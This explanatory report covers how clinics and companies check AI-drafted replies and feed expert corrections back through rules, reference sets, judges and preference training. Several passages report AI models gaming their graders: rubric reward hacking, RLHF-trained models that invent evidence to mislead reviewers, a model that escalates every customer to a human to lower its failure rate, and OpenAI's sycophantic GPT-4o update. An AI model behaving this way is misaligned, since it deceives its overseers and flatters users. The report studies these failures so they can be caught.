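A nurse has to read an AI draft before she sends it, so she can't avoid its influence. For messages about chest pain and other emergencies, the clinician can write the reply first. The model, which sees only the patient's message and record, lists what a good reply should mention, and the clinician compares the two. Staff should also write a small random share of routine replies without an AI draft, and a colleague can grade these every few months without knowing who wrote them or when. If the grades fall, the clinic has an early sign that staff are losing the skill they need to check the AI.

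## Experiments on putting corrections back into the system

After a reviewer catches a mistake, the clinic has to decide what to do with the correction. Most experiments on this use public test questions and small open models, and several replace the experts with software. They can show which method works better under the same conditions, but not how much a working clinic would gain.

Suppose a patient with a swollen ankle takes apixaban, a blood thinner. The AI's draft tells her to take ibuprofen three times a day with food, which would raise her risk of bleeding. The doctor replaces this with advice to take paracetamol and notes the reason. The clinic can use this correction in five ways:

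| Route | What the clinic stores | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Editing in place | The finished reply | This reply only |
| Knowledge base or prompt | A rule against suggesting ibuprofen to patients on blood thinners | Later replies, whenever the model receives the rule and follows it |
| Reference set | The message, the patient's record, the doctor's reply and the reason the draft failed | Which new versions of the system pass the clinic's tests |
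| Model judge's examples | The faulty draft, marked "fail", with the doctor's explanation | The judge's verdicts on similar drafts |
| Training | The message and record, with the doctor's reply as the preferred one and the draft as the rejected one | The model's weights, and so potentially every reply |

The clinic can delete a bad rule in a minute, but it has to go back to an earlier copy of the model to undo bad training.

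### Editing the draft in place

The doctor can send the model a follow-up message asking it to fix the ibuprofen advice. Or she can change the sentence herself, delete the text that depends on it, such as "three times a day with food", and let the model continue from there. Choi, Lee and colleagues (2025) compared the two methods in *In-Place Feedback*, testing five open models on mathematics, science, coding and logic problems. In place of a human expert, one program, which usually had access to the right answer, pointed out the earliest serious error and suggested a fix, and another program made the edit.

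They also tried a version in between, in which the program edited the answer but sent it back as a new message, leaving the old conversation in view. The table shows the share of problems that one small model, Qwen2.5-7B, had solved by the last round.

| | First answer | Follow-up messages | Edited answer sent as a message | Editing in place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard mathematics | 55% | 86% | 86% | 93% |
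| Graduate-level science | 10% | 46% | 61% | 69% |

Most of the gain on the science questions came from making the exact edit, while all of the gain on the mathematics problems came from removing the old errors from the text the model read. The editing program often failed to make a suitable edit. With one model, it made one only 41% of the time on the mathematics problems, so edits by real experts might produce larger gains.

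In a separate study, 15 researchers improved AI summaries of papers they knew, both by editing the text in place and by sending follow-up messages. They rated in-place editing better on all five questions, with the widest gap on fatigue. A follow-up message produced a whole new draft to reread, sometimes with earlier fixes undone. The researchers rated a mixture of the two methods highest, and some used messages to reorganise the text and edits to polish it. Most commercial providers don't let customers continue a reply from an edited point, so a clinic that rents its model may have to paste the edited text into a new message.

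A strong model might also find the mistake by itself if asked to improve the draft. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, tested this by planting errors in answers to 500 hard questions, mainly about coding, mathematics and logic. They made four faulty versions of each answer. One kind of error was to delete an essential detail, such as the part of a database command that limits what it erases. Two models then tried to improve each answer, with and without a comment explaining the fix. They repeated the test on 1,000 complaints from real conversations.

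| | Fixed without the comment | Fixed with the comment |
|---|---|---|
| Planted errors, Gemini 3 Flash | 86% | 96% |
| Planted errors, Qwen3-8B | 43% | 78% |
| Real complaints, Gemini 3 Flash | 70% | 89% |
| Real complaints, Qwen3-8B | 26% | 53% |

The stronger model needed less help, but a comment saying only that something was wrong still raised the share it fixed in a sample of the planted errors to 90%. Another model judged whether each answer had fixed the problem. Its verdicts agreed well with those of human checkers on planted errors (a kappa of 0.81) but poorly on real complaints (0.24), so the figures for real complaints are much less certain.

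### Adding a fact or a rule

Some corrections, such as a request for a vegan version of a pasta recipe, apply only to the person who makes them. Don-Yehiya and colleagues used a model to sort real complaints, and it classified only 48% as applying to everyone who asked the same question. The clinic needs a similar filter before it turns a doctor's edit into a rule.

Pelc, Kamhi and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing LLMs through human feedback*, describe a system at Intel that turns comments into stored knowledge automatically:

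1. A language model rewrites the comment so that it makes sense on its own.
2. It separates facts from guidelines about how to answer.
3. The system stores both with a cleaned-up version of the original question.
4. When a new question closely resembles a stored one, the system adds the facts to the material that the model reads and the guidelines to its instructions.

In the clinic, the note "On apixaban, so no ibuprofen" would become the fact that ibuprofen raises the risk of bleeding in patients on blood thinners. The guideline would be to check the medication list before suggesting a painkiller.

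On 30 questions about recent events, the stored comments raised the average score from a model judge from 3.06 to 3.91 out of 5. The team also tested the system with 210 comments, collected over a year, from Intel's own users who had marked an answer as bad. On 80 test questions, the system found a relevant comment 95% of the time but used it in only 61% of its answers. In one case, a user had pointed out that a manufacturer used only two of three product models, and the new answer still listed all three. So after the clinic adds the ibuprofen rule, it has to read some replies to see whether the model follows it.

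Stored rules can also make answers worse. Wang, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Improve Large Language Model Systems with User Logs*, had a model extract rules from users' reactions to earlier answers, then looked up the rules that seemed relevant to each new question. On tasks with short questions and answers, Qwen3-8B scored 72.4 without the rules and 67.7 with them.

The two results are compatible because Intel mostly tested reworded versions of questions that users had already commented on, while Wang and colleagues used new questions. A stored correction probably helps most when the same question comes back, and may mislead the model when a question only looks similar. The clinic should therefore specify which patients the ibuprofen rule covers, and the software should ideally add the rule only when the medication list includes a blood thinner. Intel's system also gave every comment equal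 weight regardless of who wrote it or when, so the clinic should record each rule's author and date.

### Adding the case to the reference set

In the reference set, the clinic stores the patient's record as it stood when she wrote. If she stops taking apixaban next month, the case must still include it, or the doctor's reply will no longer make sense. The stored case does not change any reply, but it can stop the clinic from releasing a version of the system that repeats the mistake. If the stored answer is wrong, the test scores bad versions above good ones.

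In MedCalc-Bench, the test of medical calculations, GPT-4 extracted the facts for the reference answers from patients' notes, and scripts did the arithmetic. Ye, Tawfik and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight*, audited the 1,047 answers in the test set in three steps:

1. Five copies of Gemini 2.5 Pro checked each answer and how GPT-4 and the scripts had reached it. At least four of the five found a clinically meaningful error in 279 answers, or 26.6%.
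2. Five copies calculated each answer again without seeing the old one, and they reached a consensus on 887. In 220 of these cases, the new answer differed from the old by more than 5%. In another 66, the notes did not allow the calculation at all. Together these make up 27.3% of the test set.
3. Three physicians divided up 50 of the most disputed cases and worked out the answers themselves. The old answers agreed with theirs in 10 cases (20%) and the new ones in 37 (74%).

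The agreement figures cover only these disputed cases, not the whole test. In one error, GPT-4 seems to have mistaken haemoglobin for albumin. In another, a script counted the same item twice. One question called for a sodium correction meant for high blood sugar, although the patient's blood sugar was low.

The wrong answers distorted both testing and training. Leading models scored 16 to 23 percentage points lower when marked against the old answers than against the new ones. Ye and colleagues also trained two copies of Qwen3-8B on the same 4,593 cases, one with the old answers and one with the new. On the physicians' 50 cases, the copy trained on the old answers scored 38.4% and the copy trained on the new ones scored 51.9%. That 13.5-point gain amounts to only about seven cases, all from the most disputed part of the test. On all 887 cases, the gain was 8.7 points, but the same AI process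 had produced both the new training answers and the answers used for marking. On related medical tests, the gain was about one point.

A clinic can copy the method by having a model work out each reference answer from scratch and sending doctors the cases where the two answers differ. This will miss errors that appear in both answers.

### Giving the correction to the model judge

A judge that hasn't seen the doctor's explanation may not notice when the system fixes the error. Don-Yehiya and colleagues took the cases in which only the answer written with the user's comment had solved the problem, and asked Gemini 3.1 Pro which of the two answers was better without showing it the comment. On planted errors, it chose the fixed answer 55% of the time when Gemini 3 Flash had written both answers and 81% when Qwen3-8B had. On real complaints, the figures were 34% and 54%. The judge seemed to prefer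 improvements in style over changes in substance.

Judges did worse on errors that a similar model could not find by itself, which are the errors a clinic most needs its experts to find. If the clinic asks a general judge whether its corrections improved the drafts, the judge may wrongly prefer the old ones.

The same judge did much better when it received the expected fix and had to decide whether the answer contained it, reaching the kappa of 0.81 on planted errors. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) likewise found in *Rubrics as Rewards* that judges of every size picked the better of two health answers more often with a rubric than without one, and that small judges gained most. Neither experiment tested past corrections as examples in the judge's instructions. After adding the ibuprofen draft, the clinic should compare the judge's verdicts with doctors' verdicts on new cases.

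### Training on preference pairs

To train on the correction, the clinic turns it into a preference pair. The prompt is the patient's message with the relevant parts of her record, the preferred answer is the doctor's reply, and the rejected answer is the AI's draft. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), trains the model on such pairs without a second model to predict reviewers' choices. *On-Policy Optimization with Group Equivalent Preference for Multi-Programming Language Understanding* (2025) gives the loss, the quantity that training reduces, as:

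L(θ) = −E[ log σ( β log(π_θ(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)) − β log(π_θ(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)) ) ]

Here

- x is the prompt;
- y_w is the preferred reply (the winner) and y_l the rejected one (the loser);
- θ stands for the weights of the model in training, and π_θ(y | x) is the probability that this model gives to reply y after prompt x;
- π_ref(y | x) is the same probability under the reference model, usually a frozen copy from before training;
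- β is a positive number, and a larger β keeps the model closer to the reference;
- σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), which turns any number into one between 0 and 1;
- log is the natural logarithm;
- E is the average over all the pairs in the training data.

Before training, the two models are identical, so both ratios are 1 and both logarithms are 0. Since σ(0) is 0.5, the loss for the pair is 0.69. Suppose training makes the paracetamol reply twice as probable and the ibuprofen draft half as probable. With β at 1, the expression inside σ is log 2 − log ½, or 1.39. Then σ is 0.8 and the loss falls to 0.22. The pair's influence on further training also falls, because it is proportional to 1 − σ, which has dropped from 0.5 to 0.2. The original DPO experiments found that a version without this weighting could make the model's output degenerate.

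DPO compares whole replies, so it doesn't separate the change that mattered from the others. If the doctor also cut the draft by half, training will favour short replies as well as safe ones. A clinic that wants to teach the model about ibuprofen should therefore keep a version of the draft in which only that advice has changed.

Training on every available pair can make a model worse. Wang and colleagues made pairs from user logs by having a model extract rules from the user's reaction to each answer and rewrite the answer to follow them. They then trained two models on all the pairs with DPO and tested them on four kinds of task. Scores fell in five of the eight comparisons with the untrained models, in the worst case from 46.5 to 32.6.

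The full system, UNO, is more selective. It groups similar conversations and asks the model to predict the rules for each question without seeing the user's reaction. If the predictions are close to the real rules, UNO trains a small add-on to the model for that group. It keeps the add-on only if it wins enough comparisons with the untrained model on cases set aside for testing. For the remaining groups, it trains a critic to predict what users would object to, and the original model uses those predictions to revise its answer.

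UNO scored 0.8 to 6.1 points higher than the untrained model in all eight comparisons. Simulated users supplied the feedback in these tests, but UNO also did best in a smaller test on real conversations. Doctors' corrections should be more reliable than ordinary users' reactions, but a clinic still needs to check a newly trained model before releasing it.

### Using rubrics as rewards

Experts can also guide training by writing a rubric instead of correcting each reply. In reinforcement learning, the model writes several replies to a message, a judge scores them, and training makes the better-scoring ones more likely. One of the methods that Gunjal and colleagues tried calculates the score, or reward, as:

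reward = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + w_k c_k) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + w_k)

Each w is the weight of a criterion, and each c is 1 if the reply meets the criterion and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose the rubric for the ankle message has a weight of 1.0 for avoiding ibuprofen, 0.7 for asking whether the patient can walk and 0.3 for plain language. A reply that meets only the ibuprofen and plain language criteria earns 1.3 / 2.0, or 0.65.

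Gunjal and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on 3,500 HealthBench conversations and tested it on 1,000 others. The best version gave the judge the whole rubric and asked for one rating from 1 to 10, instead of calculating the score with a formula.

| Source of the reward | HealthBench score after training |
|---|---|
| Judge's rating alone | 23.9% |
| Rating against a reference answer | 31.7% |
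| Rating with an AI-written rubric, no reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rating with the physicians' rubric | 34.8% |
| Rating with an AI-written rubric based on a reference answer | 35.9% |

Training with the physicians' rubrics led to scores 11 points higher than training with a plain rating. AI-written rubrics did as well when the model that wrote them had a reference answer, so an expert may save time by writing one good answer instead of a list of criteria. But GPT-4o mini gave the ratings in training and also graded the trained models, so some of the gain may come from learning what that judge scores highly.

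Experts may not need to grade many cases. In *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (Bansal, Amer and colleagues, 2026), a study at the investment company Vanguard, experts graded about 100 rewritten search queries and explained their grades. The team turned the explanations into a rubric with four weighted criteria and compared its scores with the experts' grades before using it. A small model trained with rewards from this rubric and an automatic measure of search quality did up to 6% better at finding the right passages than models trained on pass-or-fail rewards. The training questions came from a public general-knowledge set, not from Vanguard's customers.

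The graded reward helped because this kind of training learns only from differences between replies to the same prompt. If the model makes eight attempts, each with a 10% chance of passing, there is a 43% chance (0.9⁸) that all eight fail. A pass-or-fail reward then gives them all the same score, so the model learns nothing from them. A graded reward can still favour a near miss over a bad failure. The plain pass or fail that hamel.dev recommends for reviewers is therefore a weak training signal on its own.

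Training also teaches the model to exploit the judge's mistakes. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) trained a model on medical questions with GPT-4o mini as the judge. The study is from Scale AI, the company behind *Rubrics as Rewards*. At regular intervals, three stronger models checked the criteria GPT-4o mini had newly credited. They unanimously rejected 39% of these credits early in training and 65% by the end. With a stronger judge, GPT-OSS-120B, the share stayed between 15% and 21%. In about a third of the wrong credits, the criterion required two things and the answer supplied only one, so each requirement should have its own criterion.

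Even after training with the stronger judge, strong models grading by the rubric preferred the trained model's answers, but without the rubric they preferred the original model's. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, concise and relevant. If the clinic's rubric mostly lists things to include, training will produce longer replies, so the rubric also needs penalties for errors and padding.

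*MetaRubric* (2026) reports that revising the criteria during training raised a model's score on difficult HealthBench questions from 8.8 to 13.0. Restarting training with the finished rubric raised it only to 9.0. The useful criteria seem to depend on the mistakes the model is making at the time, so a clinic that trains in several rounds should update its rubric between them.

### When training makes errors more convincing

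Training a model on reviewers' approval can teach it to write errors that reviewers miss. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to train small models to answer questions about long stories or write programs. The reward for answers came from models trained to imitate human judgements. The reward for programs came from passing two simple tests, because people checking programs mostly wrote simple tests.

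Thirty-five people judged the answers about stories, with three minutes for each, and ten students judged the programs, with ten minutes for each. Training raised the share of answers that people approved by 6 to 14 percentage points but barely made the answers more correct. In one of the two story experiments, people accepted 41% of wrong answers before training and 65% afterwards. The share of wrong programs that people accepted rose by 18 points. The trained models invented supporting evidence for wrong answers about the stories and wrote faulty programs that passed the simple tests people ran.

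A later re-run casts doubt on the story results. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts) reports that the training code cut the stories so short that 86% to 88% of the questions became unanswerable. The reward model was not given the story, so it could reward arguments only for sounding right. With full stories, a newer model and room to reason before answering, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, whereas the original set-up had left it at about 50%.

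The re-run covered only one of the three experiments and did not repeat the human judging. When the team cut the stories again but kept its other changes, accuracy barely improved, though it did not fall as the reward rose. The team accepts that training on human approval can reward misleading answers. The 2024 figures are therefore a poor guide to how much ordinary training leads models to mislead people, but Mahmoud and colleagues' results still show that models learn to exploit a weak judge.

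A reviewer who can't see the medication list will probably approve the ibuprofen draft, and training on that approval will encourage more drafts like it. To avoid this fault, which the re-run found, a clinic should train only on verdicts from reviewers who saw the full record, and it must give the model the same information.

### Separating training cases from test cases

If the ibuprofen case is in the prompt, the judge's examples or the training data, a good reply to it shows only that the system can handle that case. The clinic should choose its test cases at random before anyone uses the corrections. All messages from one patient should go on the same side of the split, because a second message about the same ankle is nearly the same case. Testing with reworded questions is not enough. Intel's test showed that the system could use a comment when a similar question came back, but not that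 it had learned anything more general. Ye and colleagues kept their test set separate, and the physicians' 50 answers came only from that set.

A test made up entirely of corrected drafts also exaggerates improvement, because it includes only cases the old version failed. A model can give different replies to the same message, so even the old version would probably pass some of these cases on a second try. The clinic should therefore rerun the old version alongside the new one on these cases, and use fresh random drafts to estimate the overall pass rate.

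A regression test looks for good replies that a change has spoiled. Suppose the old version passes 80 of 100 reference cases and the new one passes 84:

| | New version passes | New version fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version passed | 72 | 8 | 80 |
| Old version failed | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| Total | 84 | 16 | 100 |

The pass rate has risen by 4 points, but 8 of the 80 replies that were good are now bad. Choi and colleagues call the share of correct items that stay correct the correctness-preserving ratio, which here is 90%. In their logic puzzles, the ratio stayed above 90% from one round of follow-up messages to the next, but a model could still lose some correct answers with each request for a fix.

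In the clinic, the new rule might make the model stop suggesting ibuprofen to anyone, so the reference set should also include a patient with a sprain who can safely take it.

### Choosing a route in a clinic

The doctor should correct the draft in place and briefly note the reason. Once a week, a named doctor can read these notes and decide whether each problem concerns one patient, missing information or a rule that applies more widely. If it is a wider rule, the clinic can write it, save one case where it applies and one where it doesn't, and run both with the regression test before switching the rule on.

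Clinics should usually wait to train a model on their corrections. Gunjal and colleagues used 3,500 training cases and Ye and colleagues used 4,593, while a clinic that collects 40 corrections a month would have 480 after a year. Rules are easier to test and remove than changes made by training, and they work with rented models. If the model repeatedly fails to follow a rule it has been given, the clinic can save those failures as preference pairs, check that each reviewer saw the full record, and use the pairs if it later has access to a model it can train.

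## What surveys and live systems show

Practitioner surveys and companies' reports on their own systems cover entire quality-control loops, with real customers and reviewers who have other work to do. They can reveal problems that a short experiment on one step would miss, but they can rarely prove that a particular step helped, because companies change several things at once and choose what to publish.

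### How organisations check their systems

In *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) studied AI agents, systems in which a language model carries out a task in several steps using tools such as a database. They interviewed 20 teams and surveyed 306 practitioners between April and November 2025. The main results cover the 86 practitioners who described a system in production or in a pilot.

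For the interviews, Pan and colleagues started with teams they knew at large technology companies, then looked for teams in other industries, at smaller firms and in other countries. They advertised the survey at two industry events, through an online course at Berkeley and on social media. They accept that the respondents probably come mostly from their own professional networks. The study includes no teams that had abandoned their agents.

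According to the paper's summary, 74% of deployed agents depend primarily on human evaluation. That figure comes from 31 answers to an optional question that let respondents choose several methods. Twenty-three of the 31 used human checking, but the answers don't show that it was their main method. Sixteen (52%) used a model judge, and 12 of those also used human checking. Even if the sample were random, with so few answers the true share that uses human checking could be anywhere from 57% to 86%. "Human" also covers operators and ordinary users as well as experts.

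The interviews explain why people do so much of the checking. Fifteen of the 20 teams had no benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with expected outputs). They relied on user feedback, monitoring and A/B tests, in which some users get the new version and others keep the old one. In regulated fields, teams needed months to collect and label test cases. Some mistakes also appear late. An agent that handles insurance approvals may get no feedback until a patient's approval is delayed or the company loses money.

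Every interviewed team with a model judge paired it with human review. Some had the judge score its confidence in each response, then sent experts the low-confidence cases and a random sample of the high-confidence ones. This resembles Pinterest's sampling. Fourteen of the 20 teams did not train their models further. Several said that training took a lot of work and that they would have to repeat it whenever the underlying model changed.

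The survey shows that human checking is common, but it doesn't show that checking works. It is also more than a year old. At the time, 68% of the agents took at most 10 steps before a person intervened, but teams may allow more now that models can finish much longer tasks.

### Reviewers' pay, time and use of AI

Specialist reviewers cost far more than most other people who rate AI outputs, and rates for similar work vary widely. *The AI Training Rate Card*, an analysis of advertisements by the job board AITraining.jobs, lists each platform's median advertised rate. On 4 December 2026, the medians for work in law, medicine and finance ranged from $24 an hour at Volga Partners to $300 at Surge AI. Mercor, which supplies experts to AI developers, advertises $110 to $250 an hour for doctors and $60 to $150 for lawyers, according to *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI*, a Swedish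 business report by Dagens PS. Mercor estimates that the average rate for all AI trainers is $31 an hour.

Reviewers' actual pay can differ from advertised rates. For *JudgmentBench* (2026), a study of how to grade legal work, the data company Snorkel AI typically paid lawyers $100 to $150 an hour. Other lawyers took part through their firms' pro bono programmes and received no extra pay.

*Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* describes the lower end of the market. It reports a 2025 survey of 160 US data workers, with job titles such as search quality rater and AI trainer, by AWU-CWA, a union for workers at Google's parent company, and the advocacy group TechEquity. Their median wage was $15 an hour. Two-thirds spent at least three hours a week waiting for tasks, and only 30% of respondents were paid for that time. More than half of those with a time target said it was often too short to do the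 task accurately, and 87% regularly received tasks for which they lacked adequate training.

The organisers tested the survey on union members and spread it through worker networks and social media, so it probably drew people with complaints. It also didn't measure the accuracy of anyone's work. But an organisation that buys reviews from a supplier usually can't see how long each verdict took, and it can't tell from a spreadsheet which verdicts were rushed.

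Some reviewers also use AI to do the work. Mercor requires its contractors to install time-tracking software, partly because it has caught some of them using AI to critique AI, according to Mint's *Job seekers find a new source of income*. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 155 researchers, 100 of whom had collected written answers from online workers. Of these, 44 had noticed answers written by a language model. The usual signs were an AI-like style and unusually fast completion, both weak evidence. Only five of the 44 used detection software, which is not reliable for this kind of text.

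The 44% is the share of researchers who noticed the problem, not the share of answers that a model wrote. Researchers with more than five years of crowdsourcing experience reported it more often (60%), so some of the others may have missed it. The survey asked about online workers, and nobody has published a comparable figure for experts such as doctors or lawyers. Even so, nine of the 155 researchers admitted using AI to fill in parts of the survey.

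If a contract doctor pastes each draft into a chatbot and submits the chatbot's verdict, the clinic will be comparing its model judge with another model. The judge will probably look better than it is, as it does when reviewers see its verdicts before giving their own.

### Airbnb's support staff as reviewers

Airbnb avoids this problem by collecting verdicts from its own support staff while they answer customers. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Agent-in-the-Loop*, describe the system. When a customer writes, the system searches a collection of policies, guides and past cases. It shows the member of staff two draft replies in random order, sometimes from different models. The member of staff answers the customer and records four kinds of annotation:

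1. Which draft is better, and whether it is slightly better, better or significantly better.
2. Whether they adopted a draft, with the reasons in their own words.
3. How relevant each document behind the drafts was.
4. What information was missing, such as a policy that the system failed to find or a practice that nobody had written down.

A human expert and a language model then each compare the annotations with what the staff member did in the conversation and flag any conflicts. Next, a program drops weak preferences and badly rated annotations, and a model judge removes examples that don't follow the system's instructions. The rest becomes training data for the models that find documents, rank them and write replies.

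Before this, Airbnb's annotators worked through old conversations and simulations in spreadsheets and a labelling tool, and each model update took three months. With the new system, an update takes weeks. In the live trial, 40 staff annotated more than 5,000 cases, about 11 a day each, and Zhao and colleagues report that these staff got through as much work as co-workers who did no annotation. They had several hours to answer each message, so they had more slack than staff on a live chat.

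Zhao and colleagues compared the original models with models trained on the old kind of annotations and on the new ones:

| | Original models | Trained on old annotations | Trained on live annotations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of relevant documents found in the top 75 | 0.634 | 0.670 | 0.708 |
| Share of the top 8 documents that are relevant | 0.357 | 0.394 | 0.410 |
| Helpfulness of the reply | 0.658 | 0.691 | 0.713 |
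| Overlap between the model's citations and a person's | 0.097 | 0.112 | 0.134 |
| Correctness of the reply | 0.851 | 0.868 | 0.882 |

The company's headline gains, measured from the first column to the last, are 11.7% and 14.8% on the two measures of document search and 8.4% on helpfulness. Staff preferred the new model's reply in 60% of comparisons and the old model's in 33%. They also adopted drafts 4.5% more often.

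Training on the old annotations had already produced 40% to 70% of each gain in the table. The test cases also came from the new annotation system, which favours a model trained on the same people's judgements. A model judge filtered the training data, removing 14% of the examples for document search and 35% of those for writing replies. When Zhao and colleagues switched it off, the two document-search scores and the citation score fell to exactly the levels in the middle column. Much of the advantage of live annotation may therefore come from discarding bad examples, which a company could also do with annotations collected afterwards.

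The company also found that live annotations were more consistent than the old ones. The consistency score for document relevance, for instance, rose from 0.44 to 0.92. But this score measures whether an annotation matches what the staff member did with the customer, so someone who reads the conversation a month later and reasonably disagrees with the staff member would lower it.

A separate test on about 2,000 cases compared annotations staff made during the conversation with those made after it ended. Timing made almost no difference to preferences, adoption decisions or relevance ratings. For missing information, consistency was 76.5% when staff recorded it immediately and 63.9% when they recorded it later, probably because people forget what they had to look up. Zhao and colleagues recommend recording missing information immediately if the deadline allows and leaving the other three annotations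 until the customer has a reply.

Airbnb's most useful finding for other organisations is that training a reply model on staff preferences alone can make its citations worse. When the company trained the model only on drafts that staff had marked as clearly better, helpfulness rose from 0.694 to 0.766, but the citation score fell from 0.123 to 0.109 because the model cited the wrong sources more often. When Airbnb kept only the preferred drafts that staff had also adopted, helpfulness was 0.718 and the citation score rose to 0.137. A person may prefer the friendlier of two drafts while knowing that neither is fit to send, and the record of what they sent shows which preferred drafts they considered usable.

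### A model as the inspector

People do much less of the reviewing in a newer customer-service system. *CARE* (Jiang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) describes how Keeta, a food-delivery service owned by the Chinese company Meituan, replaced GPT-5.4 with a smaller model of its own. An outside language model continuously inspects Keeta's live conversations. It ranks them by how suspicious they look and analyses the most suspicious, along with some borderline and low-ranked ones to find new kinds of failure. It doesn't see which system wrote a conversation or whether anyone has already marked it as bad. A separate review then challenges each finding, and cases without enough evidence don't count as failures.

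The inspector also looks for the cause. If the written procedure was wrong or a tool broke, staff fix the problem and leave the model's training data unchanged. If the model was at fault, the outside model rewrites the first wrong decision, and Keeta trains its own model on the correction. Keeta then tests each new version in 559 simulated conversations and compares it with GPT-5.4 on live customers, and a person must approve its release.

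| Version | Confirmed failures in simulation | Simulated cases passed | Customer satisfaction compared with GPT-5.4 in the same period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial model | 6.42% | 93.0% | −4.6 points |
| Update 1 | 4.35% | 93.1% | −8.0 points |
| Update 2 | 4.72% | 94.6% | −4.9 points |
| Update 3 | 4.47% | 95.3% | −3.1 points |
| Update 4 | 4.11% | 95.2% | +0.3 points |
| Update 5 | 1.97% | 94.1% | +1.7 points |
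| GPT-5.4 | 4.60% | 96.8% | |

The live comparison is better than Airbnb's evidence in one respect, because the two models served customers at the same time, so a busy week or a change to the surrounding software affected both. By the last two updates, customers rated the models about equally, with no statistically significant difference in either update. Serving a customer's order cost 70.5% less, though this excludes the cost of research and extra staff.

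The failure rate is harder to interpret. Jiang and colleagues have not yet calibrated it against human annotators, and they describe it as a lower bound because it excludes failures that the inspector misses. The same inspection procedure finds the mistakes that Keeta trains on, so the model may partly be learning to avoid what this inspector flags. With the first update, the failure rate fell by a third while the satisfaction gap widened from 4.6 points to 8.0. Few customers left ratings, so the wider gap could be due to chance, but if it is real, the failure rate did not reflect it.

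Keeta's tests also strengthen the case against training a model on a few hundred corrections. Jiang and colleagues used DPO to train the fourth update on 280 failures, each paired with its corrected reply. The model then handed nearly every customer to a human at the first turn and passed only 15.1% of the simulated cases. Its failure rate was 1.88%, lower than that of any version in the table, because a conversation that ends at once has few chances for mistakes. A company that tracked only confirmed failures would therefore have released it. Keeta avoided the collapse by having a copy of the model, which could see the diagnosis and the correction, score the model's own new attempts, and then training the model towards the copy's choices.

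Airbnb and Keeta measured different things, so their results can't show whether staff or a model makes the better inspector. A model can read far more conversations, but only the staff could report a practice that nobody had written down. Jiang and colleagues accept that failures caused by missing knowledge need a different remedy from their own.

### Experts' own labels need checking

*From High Recall to High Utility* (Viswanathan, Rossello and colleagues, 2026), a report from Cisco, gives a reason to check experts' work too. It describes a system that reads sales and support records and states what each customer is trying to achieve. For example, "improve network visibility to identify performance issues earlier" is a valid goal, while "run an adoption workshop" is only a next step. Cisco asked its subject experts to write customer goals to judge the system against, but some of their statements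 did not match the source document, the product in question or Cisco's own guidelines. In a later round, Cisco had the statements rewritten to fit the guidelines and reviewed again. Agreement improved substantially, though the report gives no figure.

They conclude that experts should validate candidate statements drawn from the source records instead of serving as an infallible standard. But the online workers who labelled quotations about health drifted towards GPT-4's suggestions, and experts who only approve or reject a system's candidates may do the same. In one Cisco test covering 20 customers, experts judged every recommended business outcome relevant. The recommendations may have been good, or the experts may have found it easy to agree.

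The expert should write their own version with the source record and the guidelines on the same screen, and a colleague should check it against both. The system's version should stay hidden until then, as with a model judge's verdicts.

### When user ratings outweighed expert testers

OpenAI had the same problem with preferences as Airbnb, on a far larger scale. On 25 April 2025, it finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered people, encouraged their doubts and anger, and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's instructions two days later and began restoring the previous version on 28 April. It explained the decision in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (May 2025).

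The update combined several changes, each of which had looked helpful when tested separately. One added a training reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, and people tend to approve of answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the main reward, which had limited sycophancy.

Before release, the update did well on OpenAI's fixed tests, and the small group of users who tried it in A/B tests seemed to like it. OpenAI also has experienced staff talk to each new model at length, and some of them said this model's behaviour felt slightly off. None of the release checks tested for sycophancy, so the testers' impression was the only evidence against the good results. OpenAI released the update and later called this the wrong decision.

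The favorable figures came from the A/B tests and the new reward. Both measured whether people liked an answer, so they could not show that people liked the wrong thing. The only warning came from a separate source, the testers' unease.

OpenAI says it will now treat problems with personality, reliability, hallucination or deception as grounds to block a release, even if the A/B results are good. It also promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process, give more weight to hands-on testing, and let volunteers try some versions early.

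A single failure can't show how often testers' doubts are right. OpenAI has not published how many earlier updates made its testers uneasy and then caused no trouble, and a company that acted on every doubt might never release anything. OpenAI could have tested this concern in a few days, for example by writing 50 conversations in which a user proposes something foolish and counting how often each version of the model agrees.

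### OpenAI's mental health update

Six months later, OpenAI gave outside specialists a formal part in changing how its model behaves. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes an update to GPT-5 for people who show signs of psychosis or mania, suicidal thoughts, or emotional dependence on the chatbot. The company followed five steps:

1. Define the problem by mapping the kinds of harm.
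2. Measure it, using tests, real conversations and user research.
3. Have outside mental health and safety experts review the definitions and policies.
4. Reduce the risk by further training of the model and changes to the product.
5. Measure again, and repeat where needed.

The written result is a set of guides, much like rubrics, that describe sensitive conversations and good and bad answers to them. More than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care doctors contributed by writing ideal answers, analysing the model's answers, rating them for safety or advising on the approach.

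OpenAI reported improvements from three sources, and they don't measure the same thing:

| | Fall in undesired answers, judged by clinicians, compared with GPT-4o | Share of answers graded as compliant by software, August version of GPT-5 → October version | Estimated fall in non-compliant answers in live use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar | 39% (677 answers) | 27% → 92% | 65% |
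| Suicide and self-harm | 52% (630 answers) | 77% → 91% | 65% |
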